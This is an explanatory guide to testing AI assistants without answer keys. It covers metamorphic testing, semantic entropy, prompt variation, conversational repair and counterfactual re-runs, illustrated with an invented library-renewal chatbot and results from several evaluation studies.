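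They implemented 36 of the relations and tested GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all old models now. The models answered questions about a passage, judged whether one sentence follows from another, rated sentiment, and named the relation between two things in a text. A language model did the harder rewordings. This produced 561,267 test groups, each with a source question and its follow-up.

The relations failed in 18% of groups on average. Failure rates for individual relations ranged from almost zero to 80%, and GPT-4 had the lowest failure rate of the three models, at 14%. In one case, GPT-4 correctly answered that a description of a man did not establish that he was performing, but gave the opposite answer after a paraphrase.

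The test questions came from datasets with labelled answers, so the team could also check how often a relation failed when the answer to the source question was wrong. The approximate shares of all groups were as follows.

| | Source answer right | Source answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation failed | 11% | 10% |

In the 11% of groups at the bottom left, the model answered the labelled question correctly, so an ordinary test would have found no error. If the alarm was genuine, the error was in the answer to the unlabelled follow-up, which only metamorphic testing could catch. But in a larger share, the 27% at the top right, the source answer was wrong and the relation still held. The relation failed for only about a quarter of wrong source answers, since a model that misreads a question tends to misread its paraphrase in the same way. It also failed for about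 a sixth of correct source answers, so an alarm is only a weak sign that the source answer itself is wrong.

### When the alarm is false

The team then examined a sample of the alarms by hand (967 in the results section, but 937 in the introduction and Terragni's later column). Of the sampled alarms, 62% were caused by real faults. The other 38% were false alarms or cases the team could not classify.

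Two features of the check limit how far these figures apply elsewhere. The team took the same number of alarms from every combination of model, task and relation, so relations that rarely fail count as much as those that often do. The share of genuine faults among all alarms could therefore be quite different. The three authors also divided the sample between them and report no measure of how often they would have agreed.

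The most common cause of false alarms was the rewording. A program that inserted spelling mistakes changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", and a model could reasonably fail to understand the result. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review may make the review more positive, which matters if the output is a score. In the library example, someone might reword the reader's question as "Can I renew it if it has expired?" The word "expired" suggests a library card rather than a book, so an assistant could correctly explain the book rule in response to the original question and the card rule in response to the reworded one, and the testing program would report a fault.

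Other false alarms came from comparing the outputs. The team counted two free-text answers as equivalent if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.8. This missed cases where a model said in two different ways that it didn't know, and these cases caused 31% of the false alarms in question answering. In the task of naming relations, two different answers could both be right. For example, Charles II was both the son and the successor of Charles I. These problems didn't occur when the model had to choose one of three fixed labels.

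Terragni writes that the similarity score "effectively becomes part of the oracle". The library would have the same difficulty with "Late is fine, unless another reader has reserved the book" and "Press Renew in your account and the site will tell you whether you can keep the book." Both are correct, but they give the reader different information. Metamorphic testing removes the need for an answer key, but somebody still has to decide beforehand whether the two questions mean the same thing, and then whether the difference between the answers counts.

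Running a failed test again does not reliably separate real faults from false alarms. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni repeated all 99,099 failed groups nine more times, and 28% failed on all ten runs. In the hand-checked sample, the test failed every time for 21% of real faults and 46% of false alarms caused by a bad rewording. A question whose meaning has changed will keep getting a different answer, so the most persistent failures are especially worth checking for a bad rewording.

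Checking the rewordings before the test is more effective. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing What Benchmark Scores Hide*, had one model reword test questions and other models reject any rewording that changed the meaning. People then examined 1,072 pairs of wordings and agreed with the models' decisions on 97% to 98% of them. The test questions were self-contained quiz and mathematics questions. Rewordings of the library's "it" would be harder to check, because whether they keep the meaning depends on what the reader's account shows.

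### Semantic entropy

A relation between two answers gives a yes or a no. Semantic entropy gives a number for how much an assistant's answers to one question vary in meaning. The evaluator asks the question several times, with the software sampling each answer by probability, and puts two answers in the same group if each entails the other. If *pⱼ* is the share of answers in group *j*, then

*H* = −Σ *pⱼ* ln *pⱼ*.

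The unit is the nat, because the logarithm is the natural one. Suppose the library asks its question ten times. Eight answers give the correct rule in various words, one refuses all late renewals, and one demands payment first. The groups have shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so

*H* = −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.64 nats.

Ten answers with ten different meanings would have an entropy of ln 10, or about 2.30. If all ten answers wrongly required payment first, they would form a single group with a share of 1, and the entropy would be 0, the best possible score.

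The score can also be high when every answer is correct. If six answers state the rule and four tell the reader to press Renew, neither kind entails the other, so a strict program would make two groups and report 0.67 nats, slightly more than in the first case. The formula also ignores which group is right. If eight answers wrongly said that payment was required, one was correct, and the tenth differed from both, the score would again be 0.64.

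A model that has learned a common mistake is likely to give the same wrong answer each time. In *The Confidence Manifold* (February 2026), Cho, Wu and colleagues tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions. They report the AUC, which here is the probability that a wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a right one. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. Semantic entropy scored 0.58 for Qwen2-7B, and between 0.55 and 0.60 across four models. A related method uses the probability the model assigns to its answer being true. For Qwen2-7B, this method scored at least 0.93 on three ordinary question sets but at most 0.64 on questions about misconceptions.

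The four models are small and old, and the test used prewritten right and wrong answers, so the exact figure may not carry over to answers that a current assistant writes itself. But the reason for the low score applies more generally. When a model assigns high probability to a false answer, sampling from it again produces the same answer. In the same study, classifiers trained on the models' internal activity scored 0.80 to 0.94, but training them required labelled answers, and those trained only on the misconceptions did little better than chance on most other question sets.

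In July 2026, Chakrabarti's *Reliability Scales Inversely* reported a related blind spot in long answers. Chakrabarti split long answers from four Qwen3 models (0.6 to 8 billion parameters) into claims, checked the claims against the web, and measured semantic entropy on the unsupported ones. Entropy was 28% to 34% lower on unsupported claims that directly followed another unsupported claim than on the first in a run. These later claims were also nearly four times as common (10,900 against 2,858). Entropy probably fell because the model continued confidently from the first unsupported claim as if it were established. For example, an assistant that has wrongly told a reader to pay first may then give consistent directions to the payment desk.

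This comparison covers only false claims, so it doesn't show how well semantic entropy separates false claims from true ones in long answers. The imbalance was also smaller for larger models, falling from about six later false claims for each first false claim to about two. Still, when entropy flags a claim in a long reply, the sentences around it are worth checking closely, because the ones that follow may be wrong without being flagged.

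### Asking again and asking differently

Rewording a question usually reveals more variation in an assistant's correctness than repeating it exactly. Faghih and colleagues gave four models questions from three sets, with seven equivalent wordings of each question and five samples of each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and question set, two answers to different wordings were more likely to differ in correctness than two answers to the same wording. For Qwen-3 8B on TruthfulQA, the rates were 17.2% and 6.6%. In the twelfth combination, the model got only about 1% of the questions right, so there was little room for variation. An evaluation that only repeats each question will therefore usually overstate how dependable an assistant is for readers who choose their own words.

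Average accuracy can hide how much an assistant's answers depend on the wording of a question. For each question, let *A* be the share of equivalent wordings that the assistant answers correctly. If five readers each choose a wording at random, the chance that all five get a correct answer is *A*⁵, averaged over the questions. An assistant that answers 80% of wordings correctly for every question has a 0.8⁵, or 33%, chance of answering all five readers correctly. Another assistant that answers every wording correctly for 80% of questions, and none for the rest, has the same average accuracy but an 80% chance of answering all five correctly.

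Real models can differ in this way. Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were within 0.1 points of each other in average accuracy on one test of general knowledge, but Llama 3 was 10 points more likely to get five out of five right. These calculations require the correct answers. Without them, an evaluator can measure only how often the answers differ, and the second assistant could look perfect on that measure even though it always gets the same fifth of the questions wrong.

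*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released by Google DeepMind in November 2026, combines repetition and variation. It contains 136 families of four closely related tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The researchers ran 18 models six times on each of the 544 prompts. If a model got *c* of the six runs right, the estimated chance that four runs would all be right is C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4), where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* things from *a*. One failure in six reduces this to 5/15, or a third. Multiplying the estimates for a family's four prompts gives the estimated chance that the model gets all 16 attempts right, four at each prompt.

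| Model | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, it would have got all 16 right only about 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). It did much better because it kept failing the same prompts. It had a 97.9% chance of getting at least one of four runs right and a 97.5% chance of getting all four right, so it got nearly every prompt always right or always wrong. Repeating a question to this model would have exposed very few of its errors, unless the wrong answers differed from one another. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model failed on every run.

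Varying the prompt exposes more errors. In 61% to 85% of the families where one of the top 12 models failed at all, it failed on only one of the four prompts and solved the other three on every run. Comparing different models is less dependable. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same prompt, so a library that checked its assistant against several others could have found that they all agreed on a wrong answer. In 8% of the wrong runs, a model answered a familiar version of the question and missed the changed detail. The library's fourth relation tests for this kind of mistake.

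The exam does have an answer key, and a judge model compared every response with a reference answer. The variants in a family don't always share the same answer. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that had made at least one earlier model fail, so the exam's failure rates don't represent everyday use. More than half of the prompts include images, and the images caused most of the errors. On the text-only families, the nine best models got all 16 attempts right 83% to 97% of the time.

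Everyday questions are also difficult to test because the right answer can change. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the first report from Full Fact's 2026 benchmark, covers 22 questions on subjects including voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Staff annotated the repeated answers by hand. One of the five criteria is consistency, both over time and across different ways of asking.

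Full Fact found many reliable answers and only a handful of clear inconsistencies, including a model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. A consistency test would miss other recurring faults. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several gave a rule from one part of the UK as if it applied everywhere. A chatbot that gives last year's rule every day for ten weeks would pass. If the rule changes in the fifth week, the chatbot should change its answer, but a program that checks for the same reply every day will report the correction as a fault. The library should therefore record which version of its loan rules was in force for each run, and compare only runs under the same version.

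### Choosing which answers people read

Each confirmed contradiction between two answers means at least one of them is wrong. Suppose the library tests 200 pairs of questions that should get the same answer, and people confirm that 30 pairs contradict each other. At least 30 of the 400 answers, or 7.5%, are wrong. All 400 could be wrong, because both answers in a pair may be wrong whether they contradict or agree. If the three groups in the first entropy example contradict one another, at least two of the ten answers are wrong, and possibly all ten.

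People should confirm contradictions by reading the two questions before the two answers, because bad rewordings are the most common cause of false alarms and can often be spotted in seconds. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni suggest ranking alarms by the type of relation and by how far apart the outputs are. The library might start with cases where the assistant missed the changed fact, since ignoring a reservation can cost the reader money, and end with cases where one answer only adds detail.

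Reading only the alarms would miss most of the errors if the library's assistant behaved like the models in the 2025 study. Suppose the library tests 1,000 questions, the relations fail on 180 and hold on 820, and people have time to read 200 source answers. They read 100 from each set, chosen at random, and find 50 wrong answers among the alarms and 20 among the rest. The estimated share of wrong answers is

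0.18 × 0.50 + 0.82 × 0.20 = 25%.

The unweighted error rate in the sample is 35% (70 wrong answers out of 200), which is too high because alarms make up half of the sample but only 18% of the questions. The weighted estimate implies about 90 wrong answers among the questions that raised alarms and 164 among those that didn't.

The library can look for those 164 more efficiently by asking its staff what readers commonly get wrong. If many people believe that a fine blocks renewal, a model may well have learned the same thing, and its answers will then agree with one another even if they are wrong. People should read some answers on such subjects even when the answers are consistent, and keep them separate from the random sample so they don't distort the estimate.

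## Locating a misunderstanding in a conversation

The library can't tell what to repair from a wrong answer alone, because the conversation may have gone wrong several lines earlier. Suppose a reader asks, "Can I renew it if it's late?" and the assistant replies, "Yes, you can renew it at any time." The reader asks whether there is a charge, and the assistant says no. The reader then asks whether it can wait until next week, and the assistant replies, "Yes, your card is valid until June." The reader answers, "No, I meant the book."

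In this invented conversation, the reader and the assistant are talking about different things from the first reply, but the first remark that looks odd is the one about June. Someone who examined only that remark might look for a fault in how the assistant handles expiry dates.

The earlier point is easier to find by reading backwards. *TRACE* (Zhao, Misra and Pandey, August 2026) turns this into a procedure for a program. The program first describes the mismatch between what the user expected and what the assistant gave. In the library's chat, the user expected an answer about the book and got one about the card. The program then works back from the final reply to the earliest step that contains the mismatch. Here that is the first reply, since "at any time" is true of cards but not of books.

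The program found the faulty step 72.7% of the time in a test on 60 synthetic conversations with planted faults. It could read the assistant's reasoning, searches and tool results as well as the chat. All the planted faults were in material supplied to the assistant, such as outdated documents, so the test doesn't show how well the program detects when the assistant has misread a question.

### Grounding and repair

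People constantly check whether they have understood each other, and these checks are visible in a transcript. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses "common ground" for the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and know they share. Grounding is the process of adding to it, and is complete when speaker and listener both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purposes. A chat about the weather therefore needs less grounding than a question whose answer could lead to a fine.

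Each contribution has two phases. In the presentation phase, someone says something, and in the acceptance phase, the other person gives evidence that they understood it. In one recorded example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers "no". On this account, Alan did not succeed in asking his question until Barbara showed that she had understood it.

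The most useful evidence in a chat log is usually the next message, because a reply shows how its writer understood the previous one. Clark and Brennan illustrate this with a comic exchange in which Chico, asked "Where can I get a hold of you?", replies that he is very ticklish. But a reply can fit the previous message even when there has been a misunderstanding. When the library's reader asks about payment, the reader seems to accept the first answer, just as if both people had meant the book.

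In 1977, Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks, in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, described how people deal with trouble once it arises. They called this "repair" rather than "correction" because people also search for a word or rephrase something that contained no mistake. A repair has three parts:

- The **trouble source** is whatever caused the difficulty.
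- The **initiation** signals that there is a problem.
- The **completion** resolves it, though some attempts fail.

One person can initiate a repair and another complete it. The assistant could have initiated one by asking, "Do you mean the book or your card?", and the reader could have completed it by answering.

Their recordings include a correction much like the reader's. Annie asks which ones are closed and which are open, and Zebrach points to several. "I don't mean on the shelters, I mean on the roads," says Annie. This is third-position repair, which Schegloff took up again in 1992. One person speaks, the other's response reveals a misunderstanding, and the first speaker explains what they meant. *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?* (Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß, 2026) contrasts it with second-position repair, in which the listener raises the problem first.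 The correction may come many lines after the misunderstood remark if the earlier responses didn't reveal the misunderstanding.

The words "I mean" are not enough to identify a third-position repair. In another of the 1977 recordings, Hannah says that a man will make his own paintings, Bea says "Mm hm", and Hannah changes "paintings" to "frames". Bea had understood what Hannah said, but Hannah had said the wrong word. A library reader who typed "card" by mistake might also write "I mean the book", and the assistant would not be at fault.

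### Six questions to ask of a transcript

Once the analyst has found where the conversation diverged, six questions help narrow down the cause. The step tested by the first question answered "no" is the most likely cause, though later steps may have failed too.

1. **Did the assistant receive the words?** Compare what the user typed with what the software passed to the model. A long message may have lost its last sentence.
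2. **Did it resolve what they referred to?** For each "it", "that" or "there", write down what the user meant and what the reply is about.
3. **Did it recognise the request?** "Can I renew it?" may be a question about the rules or a request to renew the book now.
4. **Did it share the background assumptions?** The reader may be thinking of a branch that has its own rules, or may assume that somebody has already renewed the book once.
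5. **Did it have the facts?** Check that the right version of the loan rules was available and covered this case.
6. **Did it word the answer so that the user understood it?** Look at what the user wrote or did next. "You can renew it unless it's in demand" may leave a reader thinking only of popular books.

This order is for checking, and the assistant may process a user's question in a different order. For instance, background assumptions can affect what "it" seems to mean. Answering the checking questions, particularly the first and fifth, sometimes requires information from outside the chat.

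The sixth question matters most when users can't judge the output. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) studied 18 public accounts of people making software with AI. One beginner rebuilt a project three times and said they couldn't read the code well enough to see what had broken. A user has to recognise that an answer was about something else before they can write "No, I meant the book." The accounts are people's own recollections, so they show that users sometimes can't identify what went wrong, but not how often.

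### A taxonomy of eleven mechanisms

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, August 2026) gives a more detailed scheme. It combines work from nine fields, including linguistics, psychology and communication engineering, to describe eleven mechanisms of misunderstanding. Eight mainly create a difference between what one person meant and what the other understood, two mainly amplify it, and one governs whether anyone detects and repairs it.

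Write *M* for the intended meaning, *M*′ for the meaning the listener arrives at, and *d* for the difference between them. A misunderstanding exists when

*d*(*M*, *M*′) ≥ *τ*,

where *τ* is the smallest difference that would change what the listener does, commits to or concludes. Whether anyone notices is a separate matter. If *q* is the probability of a misunderstanding given the conversation so far, and *γ* is the level of evidence needed to detect one, then a misunderstanding goes undetected when *d* ≥ *τ* but *q* < *γ*. Abbaschian gives no way of measuring *d* and fits nothing to data, so the notation clarifies the definitions but can't yet produce a score.

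The library examples below are invented, and the last column gives the closest of the six questions.

| Mechanism | Main role | Library example | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intent underspecification | Generates | A reader wants to "sort out my account" but can't say what needs sorting out. | None |
| Common-ground overestimation | Generates | A reader assumes that the assistant knows which branch they use. | 4 |
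| Perspective-taking failure | Generates | The assistant tells a reader to check a list that its instructions say only staff can see. | 6 |
| Encoding ambiguity | Generates | A reader takes "in demand" to mean popular rather than reserved. | 6 |
| Channel and medium distortion | Amplifies | The chat window cuts off the end of a question that was already unclear. | 1 |
| Referential misalignment | Generates | "It" means the book to the reader, and the answer is about the card. | 2 |
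| Presupposition mismatch | Generates | A reader asks why the library cancelled a renewal that never took place. | 4 |
| Pragmatic inference failure | Generates | A reader hints at needing more time by writing "I'm away until Monday", and the assistant wishes them a good trip. | 3 |
| Illocutionary force mismatch | Generates | The assistant takes a question about the rules as an instruction and renews the book. | 3 |
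| Attributional distortion | Amplifies | A reader takes a short reply as rudeness and stops asking. | None |
| Repair failure | Governs detection | Nobody checks which item "it" means. | None |

The taxonomy has no mechanism for the fifth question. An assistant that understands the reader perfectly but has last year's rules gives a wrong answer without misunderstanding anything. The six questions, in turn, leave out whether the user had a settled intention to begin with and whether either party had a chance to correct a misunderstanding. That chance is worth recording separately because a library can make corrections easier without knowing why misunderstandings arise, for example by having the assistant name the item in every reply.

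Abbaschian describes the taxonomy as a conceptual synthesis that nobody has yet validated. It comes with a coding manual and nine worked cases, but only three of the cases come from documented material. One author coded all nine, and no independent coders have tried the taxonomy. Ten of the mechanisms are rated "high" for support across fields, which reflects how many bodies of research discuss them, not how often they occur. One rose from "moderate" only because Abbaschian searched another field.

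Coders are likely to disagree about cases like the library's question, because the reader's "it" fits two of the manual's mechanisms. The manual lists an unclear pronoun as a sign of encoding ambiguity and a pronoun with two referents as a sign of referential misalignment. It gives a test for telling each mechanism from the most similar ones, but none of these tests separates these two. Abbaschian chose referential misalignment for a similar case, in which a mother asks Claire to "switch that off", meaning the television, and Claire thinks she means the oven alarm. A library using the manual would need to write down a rule for such cases before measuring agreement between raters.

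### Who asks for clarification, and who has to correct

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, counted grounding moves in real conversations. Two of their datasets, WildChat and Bing Chat, record people talking to OpenAI models. In the third, MultiWOZ, a person played the assistant. The percentages are shares of each party's own turns.

| | Model as assistant | Person as assistant |
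|---|---|---|
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| User repairs or reformulates | 23% | 7% |
| Assistant says more than the user reasonably asked for | 45% | 5% |

The paper's headline finding is that models clarify a third as often as people. But that compares assistants with users, who have a different role. The people playing assistants also clarified in only 2% of their turns. The tasks differed too, and Shaikh and colleagues warn against direct comparison between the datasets. The stronger evidence of trouble is how often users had to repair or restate a request to a model. (The 23% combines 18% for repairs and 5% for reformulations. A later remark, that restarts at 10.7% were more common than repairs, suggests that the paper may have swapped the two figures.)

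GPT-4o-mini assigned the labels. Three team members checked ten conversations from each dataset. They often disagreed at first about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up, but reached an average kappa of 0.71 with one another. The model's labels matched the team's final ones reasonably well, with an F1 score of 0.75 out of 1.

Early trouble also predicted later trouble. In WildChat, the probability that a turn addressed a failure was 12% at the start of a conversation and 30% after another such turn. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. A first misunderstanding may cause later ones, but some requests may also be difficult throughout. A model trained to predict trouble from the user's message alone scored 0.61, where guessing scores 0.5. This signal is weak, but it supports checking the user's first message for the source of the trouble.

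A model should give a better answer after a user corrects it. In April 2026, Lachenmaier and colleagues tested how five models respond when a user questions an answer. They used 2,511 mathematics problems that had an answer and 2,600 that did not. After each response, they asked "Are you sure?", asked whether the model was sure of its specific answer, or suggested a different answer, as in "Shouldn't it be 36?"

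On solvable problems, GPT-4o kept about 99% of its correct answers, but also kept 72% to 73% of its wrong ones. A DeepSeek model corrected 62% to 70% of its wrong answers, but kept only 57% to 69% of its correct ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98% of its correct answers. When it had wrongly answered an impossible problem, it withdrew the answer 34% to 46% of the time after the two neutral questions, compared with 13% after the suggestion of 36.

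These models are no longer current, and the problems were all mathematical. The follow-up questions also cast doubt on an answer but gave no information about what the user had meant, so the results may not apply to corrections such as "No, I meant the book." The results do show that a change of answer after an objection is poor evidence that the first answer was wrong. An apology is also poor evidence, so the analyst still has to check both answers against the written standard.

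The assistant's reply may also contain an early sign of a misunderstanding. When the five models answered an impossible problem with a number, they still mentioned what was wrong with the problem in 42% to 70% of cases. These figures are approximate because they come from a simple classifier with 75% accuracy. In a library transcript, a phrase such as "assuming you mean your card" would show where the assistant chose an interpretation, even if the reader skipped over it.

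### What users complain about

*UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from October 2026, contains 1,000 cases selected from the logs of a large Chinese AI assistant. Verbosity, intent mismatch and task incompleteness together accounted for 63.8% of the cases, and factual errors for 6.8%. These figures suggest that users don't mostly complain about false answers, which weakens the case for devoting most of the library's effort to fact-checking.

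The way the team selected the cases limits what this striking difference shows. They started with 71,221 sessions in which users had given explicit negative feedback. People can easily tell when an answer is too long, but they often can't tell when it is false. Suppose an assistant gives 100 long-winded answers and 100 false ones, and users object to 40 of the long-winded answers and 4 of the false ones. Counting complaints would make verbosity look ten times as common as falsehood, although the two are equally common.

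The team then removed cases where the complaint might have come from an ambiguous or unanswerable question. This makes sense for a benchmark of poor answers, but it would probably have excluded "Can I renew it if it's late?" They also limited the number of cases from common tasks, so the mix differs from everyday use. Verbosity is usually not a misunderstanding. The 63.8% is therefore a share of selected complaints and does not measure how often assistants misunderstand people or get facts wrong.

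### Finding cases in logs

Few users explain what went wrong. In Hong and colleagues' cases, 11.5% contained an explicit complaint and 39.7% contained some attempt by the user to recover. Anyone searching ordinary logs therefore needs indirect signals:

- **Correction:** the user says what they meant, as in "No, I meant the book."
- **Rephrasing:** the user asks the same thing again in other words.
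- **Abandonment:** the user leaves without completing the task, perhaps to start again elsewhere.

Shaikh and colleagues looked for restarts, in which a user opened a new session within 30 minutes by repairing or reformulating an earlier request. Among WildChat users with several conversations, 10.7% of sessions were restarts. Searching each session separately would miss these.

Each signal can appear without a misunderstanding. A reader who leaves after one answer may have got what they needed, and someone who rephrases a question may have thought of a better one. A reader may also be dissatisfied with a refusal they understood perfectly.

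*Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well a program can recognise dissatisfaction with a reply from the user's next message. The test used 824 messages from 107 ChatGPT conversations in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. About 17.8% of the messages followed such a reply. The program's score is the share of flagged messages that did follow such a reply, averaged across different levels of strictness, so random flagging would score about 17.8%.

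The best method scored 33.2%. GPT-5.1 scored about 26% when it read only the user's new message, and about 20% when it also read the assistant's reply. In one case, a user moved on to another piece of code, and the model mistook this for dissatisfaction. Some methods improved when they compared the new message with the user's previous one. For example, "SHORTER" is more informative when it follows a longer request. The dataset is small, but a library that relied on such a detector would probably get many false alarms.

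The misunderstandings that nobody noticed are a more serious problem, because they leave no signal at all. The number of corrections in a log depends on three things:

corrections = misunderstandings × share noticed × share raised.

Suppose one version of the assistant causes 100 misunderstandings. Readers notice 60% of them and raise half of those, which makes 30 corrections. A more fluent version causes 80, but its answers are so plausible that readers notice only 30% of the misunderstandings and again raise half of those, which makes 12 corrections. Corrections would fall by 60% even though unnoticed misunderstandings had risen from 40 to 56.

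The share of problems that people raise can also change. Abbaschian cites an experiment in which people started fewer repairs when they talked through a text interface, and fewer still when they knew a program had produced the words. This is compatible with the high rate of repair in Shaikh and colleagues' data, since people may raise a smaller share of a larger number of problems.

Finding the rest requires comparing what each party meant with what the other understood, using evidence from outside the conversation. Abbaschian describes a study that did this for about 13,000 expressions in recorded map-reading tasks. The study recorded the landmark the speaker meant separately from the one the listener had in mind, and found that people could appear to agree while thinking of different landmarks. A language model helped with the labelling, so Abbaschian treats the result as suggestive.

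The library can look for evidence outside the conversations, such as readers who asked about renewing, were told yes, didn't renew and were fined a week later. Staff should also read some randomly chosen conversations that ended with "thanks" and check them against the account page and the loan rules.

### The library conversation, line by line

The invented conversation from the start of this section continues for two more lines after the correction. The messages are numbered in order.

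| Line | What happens | Code |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The reader asks, "Can I renew it if it's late?" | Trouble source: "it" could mean the book or the card. |
| 2 | The assistant replies, "Yes, you can renew it at any time." | Earliest sign of divergence: this is true of cards but not of books. |
| 3 | The reader asks whether there is anything to pay. | Apparent acceptance of line 2. |
| 4 | The assistant says that there is nothing to pay. | Same divergence: true of the card, but the reader owes a fine on the book. |
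| 5 | The reader asks whether it can wait until next week. | The reader is now planning around lines 2 and 4. |
| 6 | The assistant says yes, because the card is valid until June. | The divergence becomes visible. |
| 7 | The reader writes, "No, I meant the book." | Third-position repair: the reader initiates it and supplies the intended meaning. |
| 8 | The assistant apologises and gives the rule about reservations. | The assistant corrects line 2 but not line 4. |
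| 9 | The reader writes "Thanks" and leaves. | Apparent acceptance of line 8. |

Under Abbaschian's manual, the misunderstood object is the referent of "it", the primary mechanism is referential misalignment, and repair failure contributes because the correction came late. The final state for "it" is "detected and resolved", but the reader may still believe there is nothing to pay. A program that searched for corrections would find the one in line 7 and a correct answer in line 8, and would count the conversation as a success. For each repair, the coder should therefore check every answer given since the trouble source.

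The coding locates the divergence between lines 1 and 2 but doesn't explain it. If the assistant's software searches the library's rules for passages that match each question and passes them to the model, two explanations fit every line of the conversation.

**The assistant misunderstood what "it" referred to.** The search found the rules for both books and cards, and the account page showed an overdue book, but the model took "it" to mean the card. This is a failure at the second of the six questions. The library should change how the assistant uses the account page, or have it name the item in its first reply.

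**The assistant lacked the relevant rule.** The search found only the passage about cards, so the assistant answered from that. If the search had also returned the loan rules, the assistant would have answered about the book. This is a failure at the fifth question, and the library should repair the search.

The recovery in line 8 fits both diagnoses. Once the reader writes "the book", the model no longer has to work out what "it" means, and the search has a better word to look for.

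A fuller log would help because it would show which passages the search returned. Zhao and colleagues found that this kind of evidence matters when choosing a remedy. Their program chose correctly between adding missing material and correcting existing material 33% of the time when it had only the trace. When it could open the underlying files, it was right 83% of the time according to the paper's introduction, or 96% according to the abstract. But even if the log showed that the loan rules were missing, the model might still have answered about the card if it had received them. To find out, the library would have to rerun the conversation with the rules supplied and everything else unchanged.

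## Testing the suspected cause by re-running the conversation

To find out whether the assistant misread "it" or lacked the rule about books, staff restore the conversation as it stood just before the bad reply and change only one thing. They then run the assistant many times and count how often the error goes away.

"Everything else" includes the model version, its instructions, the account page and the passages the search returned. If the search ran again, changing "it" to "the book" could also change the search results.

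| Change | Library version | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Name the referent | "Can I renew the book if it's late?" | Whether the assistant misread "it" |
| State a missing condition | "Can I renew it if it's two days late?" | Whether it assumed different circumstances |
| Supply the fact | Add the loan rule for books to the passages | Whether it lacked the rule |
| Put everything in one message | Join the reader's first three questions | Whether spreading them out caused the error |
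| Remove earlier assistant turns | Replace "Yes, you can renew it at any time" with "Acknowledged" and re-run the later replies | Whether an early answer misled later ones |

An edit can reveal more information than intended. For example, "Nobody has reserved it" would be a poor way to state a missing condition. Readers can reserve books but not cards, so the sentence also reveals that "it" means the book.

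### Twenty runs of the library's question

In this invented example, staff run the assistant 20 times in each of three conditions and mark the answers against the written standard without knowing which condition produced them.

| Condition | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Original wording | 6 |
| "It" becomes "the book" | 19 |
| Loan rule supplied, "it" stays | 7 |

The original wording succeeds 30% of the time, so a single successful re-run with "the book" would have proved little. But chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between 6 successes with the original wording and 19 with "the book" less than once in 10,000 such comparisons. Chance could easily explain the gap between 6 successes without the rule and 7 with it. The 95% interval for that difference runs from a loss of 24 percentage points to a gain of 34, so the rule may have helped a little, but it clearly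 didn't repair the answer.

The results suggest that the assistant misidentified which book was meant. If it had lacked the rule, supplying the rule should have helped, and naming the book should not have, because the passages stayed the same. The assistant might have guessed the rule, since many libraries have a similar one, but staff can check whether the passages contain it.

A second, interacting cause would produce a different pattern. Suppose the numbers had been these instead:

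| | "It" | "The book" |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 6 | 8 |
| Loan rule added | 7 | 19 |

Here the assistant misreads "it" and also lacks the rule. Adding the rule gains 11 correct answers when the question names the book, but only 1 when it doesn't. Staff who tried each change alone would have dismissed both causes. *SIRCA* (2026), a method for finding the causes of failures in AI agents, therefore evaluates combinations of up to three repairs, with a small penalty for each extra one. SIRCA only estimates the effects, but the library has just four conditions and can run them all.

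### One request spread over several messages

The best-known experiment of this kind tests what happens when a user gives information bit by bit. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban and Hayashi (2025) cut 600 complete instructions into pieces. A language model played the user, revealing at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the first message asked how long it would be before a boy was ready for a snowball fight, and later ones gave the number of snowballs he needed, how fast he made them and how fast they melted.

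The experiment compared giving a model the original instruction in one message with giving it the same instruction in pieces, one at a time. Splitting an instruction also rewords it, so a control condition listed all the pieces in one message. In two further conditions, the user repeated earlier information. Two models were tested in all five conditions on four tasks: programming, database queries, function calls and maths.

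| Condition | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All pieces joined in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a final message restating them all | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| One piece per message, each repeating the earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

The main experiment covered 15 models, six tasks and more than 200,000 conversations. Scores fell by 39% on average when the pieces arrived one at a time, even though a model could try again after each message and a single correct attempt ended the conversation as a success. When the pieces were joined, models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so rewording explains little of the loss.

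Laban and Hayashi ran each instruction ten times per condition and defined two measures from the scores:

aptitude = 90th percentile,

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile.

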